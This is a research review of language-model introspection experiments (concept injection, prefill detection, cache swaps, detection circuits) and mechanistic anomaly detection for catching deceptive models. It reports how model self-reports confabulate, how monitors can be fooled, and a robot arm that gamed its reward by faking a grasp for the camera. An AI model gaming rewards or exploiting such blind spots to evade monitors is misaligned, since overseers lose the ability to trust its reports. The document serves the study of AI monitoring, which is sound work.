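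String probabilities favoured the right sentence more often than chance in every model. In the small models, they also did better than asking the model which sentence fitted the context. But in some of the larger models asking worked much better, and Gemma 4 31B chose correctly in up to 95.3% of cases. Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely produce sudden bold type or capitals, so the marking itself makes both sentences improbable and obscures the difference in meaning.

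To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random strings of punctuation. Asking a model to choose and comparing its probabilities both became less accurate, but the probabilities generally lost more accuracy. Asking significantly outperformed the probabilities in twelve cases, up from five. An odd style therefore affects a model's surprisal more than its judgement of what a sentence means. This is useful for anyone who wants the judgement, but Pasternak measured accuracy and did not test whether the models had access to their own states.

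Statements of confidence show a similar gap. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the log probabilities of an answer's tokens explained only 4.9% of the variation in how confident the model said it was. The ratings weren't just noise, because when a model rated the same answer twice, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.63. Some of the gap is reasonable, because several good phrasings can split an answer's probability without making the answer any less likely to be right.

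The network may still contain the information missing from these reports. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model to identify the sentence. Early in the model's training, a probe could identify it 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were no better than guessing. By the end of its basic training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found that none of eight open models could report better than chance whether someone had altered their computation, although they contained the information needed to do so. Both studies used artificial alterations, so their results bear only indirectly on surprise at ordinary text.

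### A word the model did not choose

Researchers can also use prefills to test what a report depends on. A prefill is text that someone places in the model's turn, so that the model appears to have written it. If the model later says it didn't mean to write the text, researchers can look for the internal information that produced this answer.

In a test of Anthropic's Claude models, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked it to say the first word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Normally the model said, correctly, that it was an accident.

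He then repeated the test with concept injection, adding a vector for bread to the model's activations while it read the original sentence. The text and the forced reply were unchanged, but the model now often answered that it had meant to say "bread". In one case it made up a story to explain why the word had come to mind, then backed away from it because it was so strange.

Several controls support the idea that the model was checking the word against its earlier activations. Lindsey used 50 random combinations of sentence and word, and compared the results with injections of an unrelated concept to test whether any interference would have the same effect. Injecting the matching concept after the forced reply, during the question about that reply, did not have a similar effect. The model could still copy out the original sentence, at least at suitable injection strengths, so the vector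 had not simply replaced the sentence the model read.

The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study. It peaked at a different layer from the one where these models best detected injected concepts, which suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

The injection left the conversation unchanged, so it shouldn't have mattered so much if the model had judged the word only by rereading the conversation. Lindsey concludes that the model uses its earlier prediction of what it was going to say. This is still surprise in the everyday sense, since the model disowns a word it didn't expect. But the result depends on *which* concept was present beforehand, so a record of the size of the surprise would not be enough to explain it.

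### Swapping the stored intention

G. and Lindsey's prefill experiment examined both the implicit reaction and the explicit report. They started with eight pairs of requests, on subjects including sport, philosophers and inventions. Each pair had an open request, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and a specific one, which in this case would ask the model to describe haggis and explain why it finds the dish interesting.

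Chat models seem to settle on a topic before they begin to answer an open request. In 50 attempts at each request, the Instruct version of Llama produced fewer different topics than the base version and repeated its most common topic more often, in all eight subjects. A prefill such as "Haggis is" can therefore conflict with the model's plan, even though haggis is a valid answer to "Think of a food".

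To test whether this conflict affected the model's certainty, the researchers put the same opening after both kinds of request. They took each opening from the model's own answer to the specific request, so an unfamiliar writing style was unlikely to explain any difference. In every subject, the Instruct model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher after the open request, where the opening went against its plan. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because it had no firm plan and the opening narrowed what could follow.

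In the explicit test, the researchers told the Instruct model there was a 50% chance that they had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to answer the request, examine its answer and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled". The researchers wanted to know whether it reached the verdict by comparing the answer with an intention it had stored while reading the request.

When a transformer reads a text, it saves intermediate results called keys and values for each position, which its attention heads consult later. The researchers replaced the saved results for the user's request with those from the paired request. They could do this after the answer was complete, so the swap left the answer and the activations behind it unchanged and could affect only the later analysis and verdict.

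They made the swap in both directions:

- **Creating a false alarm.** The model answered an open request freely, perhaps by writing about pizza, and normally said "not prefilled". The researchers then swapped in the saved results from the request about haggis. This produced a false verdict of "prefilled" in all eight subjects for at least one choice of when to start the swap. Starting it at the first generated token worked in five of the eight.
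- **Hiding a real prefill.** The model received an open request and an opening such as "Haggis is". In the five subjects where short openings reliably triggered detection, it gave "prefilled" a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99. After the researchers swapped in the matching specific request, the probability fell to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four.

The swap had a large effect, although the numbers overstate it a little. The method had several chances in each subject because success at any starting point counted, and the second test left out subjects in which the model already had trouble detecting prefills.

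The model also may not be comparing its answer with an *intention*. The saved results contain the request as well as any plan the model formed while reading it. After the swap, they may represent a question about haggis while the answer is about pizza, which would look wrong even to a reader with no plan. Lindsey's test is stronger on this point, because the model could still copy the original sentence when the injected concept changed its verdict. Under either reading of the swap, the verdict depends on whether the answer's content matches content from earlier in the conversation.

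The experiment also gives a reason to distrust the model's explanation of its verdict. Its instructions were to look for abrupt changes of style and phrases it wouldn't naturally use. In one published transcript with a real prefill, it explained that its first sentence was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". But the swap could reverse a verdict without changing a word of the answer, so the answer's style cannot explain the reversal. The model can therefore give a correct verdict with a confabulated reason, one that had little to do with the verdict.

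### Is the comparison just surprise again?

A mismatch between the plan and the answer could still have raised the internal surprise signal, and the model could have based its verdict on that signal. G. and Lindsey tested this by splitting the effect of the swap into two parts.

At each layer, the researchers calculated what the attention heads retrieved from the original request and from the swapped one. The difference is the change that the swap makes to the model's activations. They split this change into a component along the directions that tracked surprise and entropy and a component perpendicular to all of those directions, then added back one component at a time.

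Swapping the surprise component alone didn't change the verdict, and the remaining component reproduced the full effect. So the information that reversed the verdict didn't pass through the identified surprise directions, even though steering along them changes how certain the model is.

The test shows only that the verdict does not depend on the surprise and entropy directions that the researchers found. Those directions occupy just part of the activation space, and many other small sets of directions would presumably have had no effect on the verdict either. The model might also encode how unexpected its answer was in some other form. Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads could check an answer against an earlier prediction and produce something like a likelihood. The verdict would then depend on a kind of surprise, but one that the model calculates by comparing specific contents.

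G. and Lindsey ran the prefill and steering experiments only on Llama-3.1-70B, mainly the Instruct version, which was well behind the best models when they published. The requests were also short and simple. A model working as an agent reads web pages, files and the output of other programs between its own messages, and no one knows how either mechanism behaves when the model's text alternates so often with text from other sources.

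Other research makes the separation between behaviour and report more plausible. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) changed two sets of directions in a small Qwen model. Changing one set altered the colour the model reported but not the conclusion it drew from the colour, and changing the other did the opposite. In a second model, however, changing the reported colour also changed the conclusion about half the time. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that the directions that change how much risk a model takes differ from those that change how it describes its own attitude to risk. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that what models flag as foreign and what they act on depend on different cues.

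Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that, to show access to internal states, a report must also be one that the model could not have produced from the text alone. The swap and the injection meet this condition because they changed the model's answer without changing the visible text. They are therefore better evidence about what a report relies on than a correlation between judgements and probabilities.

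On this evidence, surprise can shape how a model continues a text, but its explicit report about that text relies on comparing contents. To make this comparison, the model needs some representation of what the answer should have been about, which a threshold on surprisal doesn't provide. This is still much less than knowing what process produced the text (sense (c)). The instructions had already told Llama that researchers might have written its opening, so it could use that explanation once it found a mismatch.

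## Can a model report that something is wrong without knowing what it is?

A language model can correctly report that something is wrong but be mistaken about what it is. When Lederman and Mahowald disturbed the activations of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, it detected the disturbance in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer they disturbed. It named the disturbance correctly in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer, and about three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". This suggests that a model can report a problem without having a description of it (sense (a)). However, only the activations were unusual, and the text was the same with and without the disturbance.

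### The concept-injection test

The test comes from Lindsey's study of Claude models. To get a vector for a concept such as bread, he prompted the model with "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before the answer. He then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. This removes what the requests share and leaves roughly what is specific to bread.

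The test adds the vector to one layer's activations during a different conversation. A researcher tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half the trials. He then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before the question and continues through the answer.

Detecting a vector correctly is more informative than naming it correctly. A vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model that has written "the thought is about" may finish with "bread" without having recognised anything. The vector has no such connection with the word "yes", which the model uses to report that it has detected something.

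A model could also notice the injection by reading the odd words it has already written. In one late-layer trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. Lindsey did not count such answers as successes. The model had to answer coherently, report detecting an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly.

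Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. The best layer in Opus 4.1 was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey saw no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

The 20% counts only trials in which the model both detected and named the concept, so it doesn't show how often the model detected something without identifying it. Some of Lindsey's other trials suggest that this happened. Subtracting a concept vector worked about as well as adding one, at a suitable strength, but the words the model then named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", showed no discernible pattern. The model also noticed something in 9 of 100 trials with random vectors, which represent no known concept, although these vectors had to be larger. Lindsey suspected that the detections could be genuine and the names confabulated.

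### Detection rates and naming rates

Lederman and Mahowald scored detection and naming separately. They gave almost the same test to Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts and a range of layers and strengths, for a total of 61,575 injection trials on Qwen and 26,272 on Llama.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, most sensitive layer | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
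| Detection, least sensitive layer | 3.6% (layer 80) | 4.3% (layer 70) |
| Correct name, best layer | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| Correct name, worst layer | 1.3% (layer 80) | 0.7% (layer 80) |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The detection rates leave out garbled and off-topic answers, which strong injections often cause. In Qwen, the best layer for detection was far from the best layer for naming, which suggests that the two depend on different processing.

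They hypothesize that detection is content-agnostic: the signal behind it carries little or no information about which concept was injected. The model names the right concept only when the injection happens to push that word into its answer. Otherwise it gives a default answer, so its wrong guesses should reflect what it tends to say anyway.

Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers (74.8%) were "apple". "Dog" came second with 6.0%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, and Llama's guesses followed the same pattern.

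The grading weakens this evidence a little. Another language model graded the answers and was told to be very lenient, so "cold" counted as correct for snow, and only clearly unrelated guesses counted as wrong. The analysis of wrong guesses therefore excluded near misses. But this can't explain the main result. Even with near misses counted as correct, Qwen's naming rate never exceeded 13.9%, so most of its detections at layer 30 came with a clearly wrong name or none.

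Nobody has fully explained why models so often guess "apple" when they misidentify an injected word. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word", but only 2.4% when asked to "Pick a random word". Without an injection, the test question never raised the probability of "apple" above 0.014% at any layer. Llama hardly ever answers "apple" when asked to name a word, but "apple" was still its most common wrong guess. Lindsey had earlier found that "apple" and "elephant" were the most common false alarms in a version of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals.

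### Are the models just saying yes?

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. They measured the difference between the logits, or raw scores, for "YES" and "NO". At the earliest layer and greatest strength, an injection moved this difference towards "YES" by 3.19 when they asked about injected thoughts and by 3.22 when they asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

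The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength. After adjusting for the model's usual preference for "NO", its detection accuracy appeared to be as high as 97.3%, but the general shift explained all of it. Without the adjustment, the model initially favoured "NO" by 3.96, so even a shift of 3.19 left "NO" ahead on average.

The larger models didn't show this general bias. Lindsey found no rise in "yes" answers when he injected concepts during unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald asked 20 such questions and ran 15,000 injection trials per model. On the question about breathing underwater, Qwen said "yes" in 0.4% of trials and Llama in none. On most of these questions, the injection also favoured "no" inside the network. The main exception for Qwen was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", where the "yes" rate rose to 22.7%, possibly because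 the model tends to guess "apple" when asked to name an injected concept.

Questions with the same framing as the real test cast more doubt on the models' reports. Lederman and Mahowald showed the models a transcript of the injection test and asked whether the model in the transcript had received an injection. The models had no evidence about this, yet at many layers they said "yes" about as often as when asked about themselves. Reports at those layers are therefore poor evidence of detection.

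At the better layers, Qwen made reports about itself more often than about the other model, but it still agreed with some strange claims. With the strongest injections at layer 30, it said in 29% of trials that it could feel its hands. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it said "yes" in 16.3% of coherent answers, but it always said "no" without an injection. Both rates were lower than the rates at which it reported injected thoughts at the same layers, which were between 30% and 60%. Some detection therefore remains after these controls, but the raw rate probably overstates it.

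In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald argued that the gap at the better layers showed "direct access", meaning that the model consulted its own state instead of inferring the injection in some other way. They later noticed that the question about another model used a much longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself with a similarly long prompt, reports at the early layers were just as rare, so the gap seemed to come from the prompt's length rather than from which model the question was about.

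They then wrote a short prompt about a second model called "Chat". Reports about Chat were much more frequent than with the long prompt, though often still less frequent than Qwen's reports about itself. This gap gives some support to direct access, but they say they are less confident in it than before. Withdrawing this claim doesn't undermine the finding that Qwen often detects an injection without naming it, because a content-free signal could reach the answer by either route.

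The absence of false alarms also doesn't show that the true false positive rate is near zero. If Qwen's rate were 10%, 30 trials would still produce no false alarms about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ = 0.042). At 95% confidence, zero false alarms in 30 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%, and zero in 50 with a rate of up to about 6%. This uncertainty matters little at layer 30, where Qwen's detection rate was 53.9%, but false alarms could account for all of the detections at the least sensitive layers.

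### Changing the name without changing the detection

If detection and naming use different mechanisms, it should be possible to change one without changing the other much. Lederman and Mahowald tried this in two experiments, and in a third they compared the timing of detection and naming.

The priming experiment replaced the model's "Ok." reply to the researcher's introduction with the concept itself, such as "Bread." Qwen's rate of correct names rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, from 6.1% to 23.8% at layer 35. Its detection rate rose by at most 11.4 points, from 22.7% to 34.1% at layer 75. In Llama, the largest gains were 9.3 points for naming and 7.8 for detection. Naming improved more than detection at every layer in both models.

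This shows that a model can detect that something is wrong without identifying it, but it isn't strong evidence that the detection signal lacks content. People also find it easier to recognise a name than to recall it, and failing to recall a name doesn't mean they have no memory of the person. If a model's detection signal contains a little information about bread, the model might need only a reminder to name the concept.

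The next experiment stopped the injection at the end of the researcher's question, before Qwen began its answer. Detection stayed almost the same, but Qwen mentioned the correct concept much less often for injections between layers 50 and 90. That fits the idea that Qwen names the concept because the injection keeps pushing it towards the word. But between layers 20 and 40, stopping early made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. This range includes the layers where Qwen's reports about itself most clearly exceeded its reports about another model, so the experiment supports the idea least where the detections are most trustworthy.

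The timing experiment used those better layers. Wrong guesses, including "apple", appeared about 12 words into the answer. Correct names appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 for injections at layer 35. Another model graded the answers word by word and often found that the first token already showed whether Qwen was reporting an injection, with wrong names coming next and correct names last. If Qwen had detected the injection by recognising bread, "bread" should have been available as soon as it answered "yes".

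### The comparison with human self-knowledge

Lederman and Mahowald compare this pattern with an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often explain their own behaviour by making up plausible causes. In one of their studies, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice. In Lederman and Mahowald's comparison, the model also has a genuine internal signal that something is unusual and fills in the rest with a guess.

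The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the shoppers were wrong about the cause of their choice, whereas Qwen was wrong about the content of the injected thought. The prompt already included the explanation that a researcher might inject thoughts, so Qwen is repeating it when it says that someone has injected one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model could find the process behind an anomaly, sense (c), on its own.

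### Evidence carriers and gates

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B produces these reports. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. To see how later layers processed the injections, they used transcoders, which are separately trained networks that approximate part of a layer with more interpretable features.

They first had to rule out the possibility that models detect a concept just because its vector points partly along a single direction in the activations that makes them say "yes". In that case, a vector made by subtracting concept B from concept A could trigger detection, but its exact opposite could not, because it would push the model towards "no". They tried both vectors for pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, and both triggered detection in 23.3% of the pairs. For pairs of concepts that the model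 usually missed, the figure was 3.2%.

The process they found instead has four steps:

1. **The default.** Without an injection, features in the later layers promote the answer "No". Macar and colleagues call these gates. Many of them also respond to text in which someone is about to answer a question negatively.
2. **The evidence.** An injection activates features in the layers just after it, called evidence carriers. Each responds to a push in a particular direction. Some relate to the concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to granite. Others respond to general features of text, such as interjections.
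3. **The suppression.** The evidence carriers reduce the activity of the gates. Different concepts activate different carriers, but they converge on many of the same gates.
4. **The answer.** If the gates become quiet enough, the default "No" loses its hold and the model can report a detection.

This invented example has three carriers and one gate. The gate's value starts at 10 and falls by the sum of the carriers' values. The model outputs "No" if the gate's value stays above 5.

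| Injection | Food carrier | Stone carrier | Star carrier | Gate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | No |
| Bread | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Granite | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Bread, weakly | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | No |

The carriers distinguish bread from granite, but the gate has the same value for both. Anything that reads only the gate can detect that something happened but not what. The real network has hundreds of thousands of carriers, many gates and more complicated arithmetic, but it loses information in much the same way, and surprisal has the same limitation.

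Macar and colleagues tested the gates by changing their values directly. When they reset the top gates during injections to the values they have without an injection, the default "No" returned and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from an injected run into a run without an injection, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Changing the features that most directly promoted "Yes" had no meaningful effect, so detection depends more on suppressing the default "No" than on promoting "Yes". This resembles the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku where recognising a name switches off a default refusal to answer.

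The evidence for the carriers is less direct. Removing their response to an injection roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, which confirms that the carriers suppress it. But removing the top-ranked carriers alone reduced detection only slightly. The model's evidence of an injection seems to be spread over so many features that no small group is essential.

Naming the concept depended much less on the gates. To measure naming separately, the researchers began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, and let it supply the name. The model was right in 57.7% of trials, and in 46.2% after they reset the gates. Information about the concept must therefore reach the answer by other routes. But the vector itself pushes the model towards the word, so a correct name doesn't show that the model had recognised the concept before the researchers made it give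 one.

Lederman and Mahowald's term "content-agnostic" therefore seems right for the verdict but not for the whole network. Some of the features that lead to the verdict respond to particular concepts, which is sensitivity to the odd property, sense (b), but the verdict itself contains no description of that property. However, the two studies used different models, and most of the circuit evidence comes from this one version of Gemma.

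### Why chat training matters

The default "No" seems to come from training after the model has learned to predict text. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Lindsey had also found that base versions of Claude models gave many false alarms and could not distinguish trials with an injected thought from trials without one.

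Macar and colleagues traced the change in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish copies from each stage of training. After training to imitate good example answers, the model reported detections 11.5 percentage points *less* often when there was an injection than when there wasn't. The change came with direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. After this stage, the model reported detections 9.8 points more often when there was an injection than when there wasn't.

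They then trained the earlier copy themselves on 5,000 pairs of answers, in several ways:

| Training | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Preferred and rejected answers, compared by DPO | +14.4 points |
| The same, with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 points |
| Preferred answers only | −13.5 points |
| The same pairs, with the preferences reversed | −21.8 points |

The contrast between better and worse answers therefore seems to matter more than the good answers. The topic mattered less, because training on any one type of data produced some ability to discriminate. Macar and colleagues don't know why this type of training has this effect. A plausible guess is that it teaches the model not to make unsupported claims, so it would answer "No" by default unless it had evidence otherwise. Consistent with this, the main gate responded much more weakly to injections in Gemma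 before chat training.

Chat training also seems to hide some detections. Many chat models learn to deny having thoughts, and removing a direction in the activations that promotes refusals can weaken this habit. When Macar and colleagues removed it in Gemma, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald looked at trials where the models denied an injection. They found that the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the last layers suppressed it. So an answer of "no" doesn't show that the network failed to register the disturbance.

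### Reporting where instead of what

Models can sometimes report *where* an injection occurred, even when a general bias explains their "yes" answers. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B which one it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time (chance is 10%). It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time (chance is 50%). A bias towards "yes" can't help with either question. Both abilities were strongest for injections in early layers and disappeared for later ones.

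In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how models produce such an answer. They injected a concept vector at one of ten words, or nowhere, and asked the model to give the word's label or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so they didn't need another model as a judge, and the tested model couldn't use its own earlier words as a clue. They tested versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma with 4 billion to 12 billion parameters.

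The researchers found two groups of attention heads. In the middle layers, 32 "gate heads" affect whether the model reports a position, while one or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which position it reports. To separate the two roles, they took the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the word from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' run in only 3% to 5%.

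This differs from Macar and colleagues' account, in which no single head or attention layer was critical and the components that contributed most were MLPs, which process each position separately. The two accounts may well be compatible because the tasks differ. Lindsey's version of the test continues the injection through the answer, so the disturbance is already present where the model has to respond. Zou and colleagues disturbed a single earlier word, so attention heads had to carry the information from there to the answer. They also selected their 32 heads as a group, and a group can matter even if no single head in it does. Both studies found a mechanism that can hold back a report even when information about the disturbance is available elsewhere in the network.

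False alarms were much more common in this task. Without an injection, Qwen still named a position in about 11% of trials, Llama in about 37% and Gemma in about 12%. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, Llama did so in 87% of trials. Models that can detect injections therefore don't always have a near-zero false positive rate, and the rate may depend on how the researcher asks.

The ability to report a location might also be less impressive than it sounds. Rubin and colleagues compared a probe's success at locating an altered sentence with the model's own answers. When they tested OLMo 3 before any training, the probe identified the right one of nine sentences 37.2% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Even random weights therefore preserve some information about where the disturbance was, so training a model to report the location may require little more than teaching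 it to use a signal that the architecture already provides.

How much of that signal reaches the answer depends heavily on the injection layer. The trained model's score of 89.6% came from injections at layer 0. For strong injections at layer 6, its answers were right only 37.7% of the time, while the probe was right 83.1% of the time. This gap is another reason not to treat a failed report as proof that the information is missing, although the comparison favours the probe because it learned from labelled examples.

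### Is the detector a thermostat?

Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could detect injections by measuring the overall size of the activations and printing "my activations were altered" whenever that size passed a threshold. Its reports would depend on the model's internal state and would often be correct, but the rule would not understand that state.

The real detectors are more selective than this, because the direction of the disturbance matters as well as its size. When Zou and colleagues injected random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors, the models located them less often than they would have by guessing among the ten words. In the first step of the gate heads' computation, the main change caused by the injection was only 1.08 to 1.22 times larger for concepts that the models located well than for ones they located poorly. How strongly the heads read that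 change differed more, by a factor of 1.20 to 1.80.

Rubin and colleagues had more success with random vectors. When they injected vectors at layer 6, the model located 32.6% of the random ones, compared with 42.8% of the concept vectors. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Zou and colleagues' result, because the tests differed. Rubin and colleagues used injections four times the typical size of the model's activations, and their model had to choose one of the nine sentences. In Zou and colleagues' test, a model that was unsure could answer "none", which counted as an error.

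Selectivity doesn't make the answer more informative, though. In that respect it is still like a thermostat's, even though the mechanism that produces it is much more elaborate.

### From unusual activations to unusual inputs

A concept-injection test adds a vector to a model's activations while the text stays ordinary. An unusual input, such as the shop chatbot's block of data, changes the activations through the network's normal processing. Those changes may be smaller than an injection, or lie in directions that are common in the model's activations. Strange text is also common in training data, while nobody injects vectors during ordinary training. A detector that works for injections might therefore miss strange text completely.

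The evidence on this is mixed. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, but nobody injected the concept directly into the model's activations. Four open models still often reported an injection, even when the instructions told them to distinguish the two cases. This counts against the claim that models monitor the activations themselves. But it is mildly encouraging for getting models to flag strange inputs, because it suggests that text can trigger the same report.

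Other results suggest the opposite. In the priming experiment, the word "Bread." appeared for no reason in the model's own turn, but neither Qwen nor Llama reported an injection when there was none. Zou and colleagues replaced the usual words in the list with the concept words themselves, without an injection, and the models rarely picked them out. In both cases, the models could have noticed the strange word and correctly decided that it wasn't an injection. These tests show that odd words don't automatically trigger the report, but they don't show that the models failed to register them.

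The wording of the question matters too. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment. Injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but only two of the answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. Macar and colleagues also gave no background and asked "Notice anything unusual?". Both models they tested missed more injections and gave more false alarms than with the original question. The models did best when the researcher had told them what kind of anomaly to expect, which isn't possible when the anomaly is unknown.

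A more direct test would be to give Gemma a range of strange texts and check whether its gates become less active. If they did, the circuit might respond to unusual inputs in general, as well as to injections. If they didn't, models might need a separate mechanism to report that an input is unusual, and we could learn little about that mechanism from the finding about "apple".

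## Is it enough to explain why normal inputs are normal?

In principle, an explanation of normal behaviour could be enough, because a detector could flag whatever the explanation fails to cover. It would not need a theory of what had gone wrong or advance information about the kind of anomaly. In practice, the detectors researchers have tested on language models and image classifiers use statistical substitutes for an explanation, with mixed results.

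### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano described the standard example in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

A diamond sits in a vault, and an AI model is very good at predicting what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will still be there. But the model may predict the same pictures whether the diamond stays where it is or a thief takes it and alters the cameras so that it only seems to be there.

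Scoring the pictures by surprisal doesn't help detect the theft, because the cameras show a diamond on its stand every day, so surprisal is low whether or not the diamond has been stolen. The model must receive some evidence of the theft, or it couldn't take the theft into account. But that evidence may be one small detail in an ordinary scene.

The model normally predicts a diamond because stable objects keep reflecting light in the same way, but in the theft it predicts one because somebody has faked the picture. Christiano suspects that no thief could take the diamond and leave the picture unchanged *for the normal reason*. Even an atom-for-atom replica would break the explanation, because atoms normally stay in place when small disturbances fail to move them, whereas the swap was an enormous disturbance carefully planned to leave the same arrangement behind.

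This only works if the model handles the two situations differently. A model that predicts a diamond whenever one was visible a minute earlier, regardless of any thieves, would make the same prediction for the same reason in both situations, so inspecting its workings would not distinguish them.

Mechanistic anomaly detection therefore looks for inputs that a model handles in an unusual way, whether or not the inputs themselves are unusual. The shop's chatbot might process the block of data just as it processes any delivery query, by finding the order number and looking it up. The message would have a high surprisal, but the reason for the reply would be normal. Ordinary text can also be produced for an unusual reason. In one of ARC's examples, a character in a story answers a factual question incorrectly. The model may have written this because it can't answer the question correctly, or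 because it predicted that the character would get it wrong.

### The procedure

The proposal has four steps:

1. **Collect trusted data.** For the vault, these are cases in which the diamond appeared on camera and had in fact stayed put.
2. **Choose a property of the model's output to explain**, such as how strongly the model predicts a visible diamond. Call this number *f*(*x*) for an input *x*.
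3. **Search for an explanation** of why *f* takes the values it does on the trusted data.
4. **Test the explanation on a new input**, *x*\*, by working out how much of the difference between *f*(*x*\*) and the trusted average it accounts for.

Suppose *f* averages 0.90 on the trusted data and is 0.98 on the new input. If the normal reasons account for 0.07 of the 0.08 difference, there is little to worry about. If they account for only 0.01, something else produced most of the difference, and the detector flags the input.

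ARC wants an explanation in terms of the model's weights and the properties of its inputs. It isn't enough to say that the model predicts a diamond because its training rewarded accurate predictions and diamonds usually stay where they are. The same training also produced the model's prediction in the theft, so this explanation doesn't distinguish the two cases. A proof would be out of reach for a large network, so ARC hopes to use "heuristic arguments", which are less strict and open to revision. In 2022 it had no adequate definition of an explanation, and a major aim of Christiano's post was to show why one would be useful.

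### Nobody has to understand the explanation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a network's parts do in terms people can understand. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner et al., 2024) says that anomaly detection doesn't need such explanations.

Researchers could draw a diagram of a small network, colour in the parts that account for its output on trusted data, and label those parts "diamond", "door" and so on. If the coloured parts predict one output for a new input and the network produces another, an uncoloured part must have contributed. This test would work without the labels, because it depends only on which parts are coloured.

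The detector could therefore have an account of what is normal (sense (d)) in a form that no person can read. It would explain why the *model* behaves normally, which isn't quite the same as explaining why customers write in sentences. It also wouldn't describe the anomaly (sense (a)). Jenner and colleagues do think that many methods could help with a description by showing researchers which unusual part of the activations to study.

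They also acknowledge that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism. What counts as one currently depends on intuition.

### Why not look for unusual activations?

A simpler plan is to record a model's activations on trusted data and flag any new input whose activations look different. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, a short talk on ARC's work, explains why this may not be enough. He starts with a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. It learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to grasp the ball. An AI that cheats like this would probably have different activations from one that does the task, so it is natural to look for unusual activations.

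Neyman sees two problems with a simple outlier detector. It treats all directions in the activations as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour far more than others, and it may fail when the anomaly isn't a linear function of the activations. He proposes instead finding the features that explain why the model does well on trusted data and using only those to predict how well it will do on the new input. If the model does well and the features don't predict it, the detector flags the input.

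Neyman's example of a feature, the product of three activations, shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose each activation is either 1 or −1, and the model does well on trusted data because the product is always 1. The combinations (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) occur equally often, so each activation averages zero and no two are correlated.

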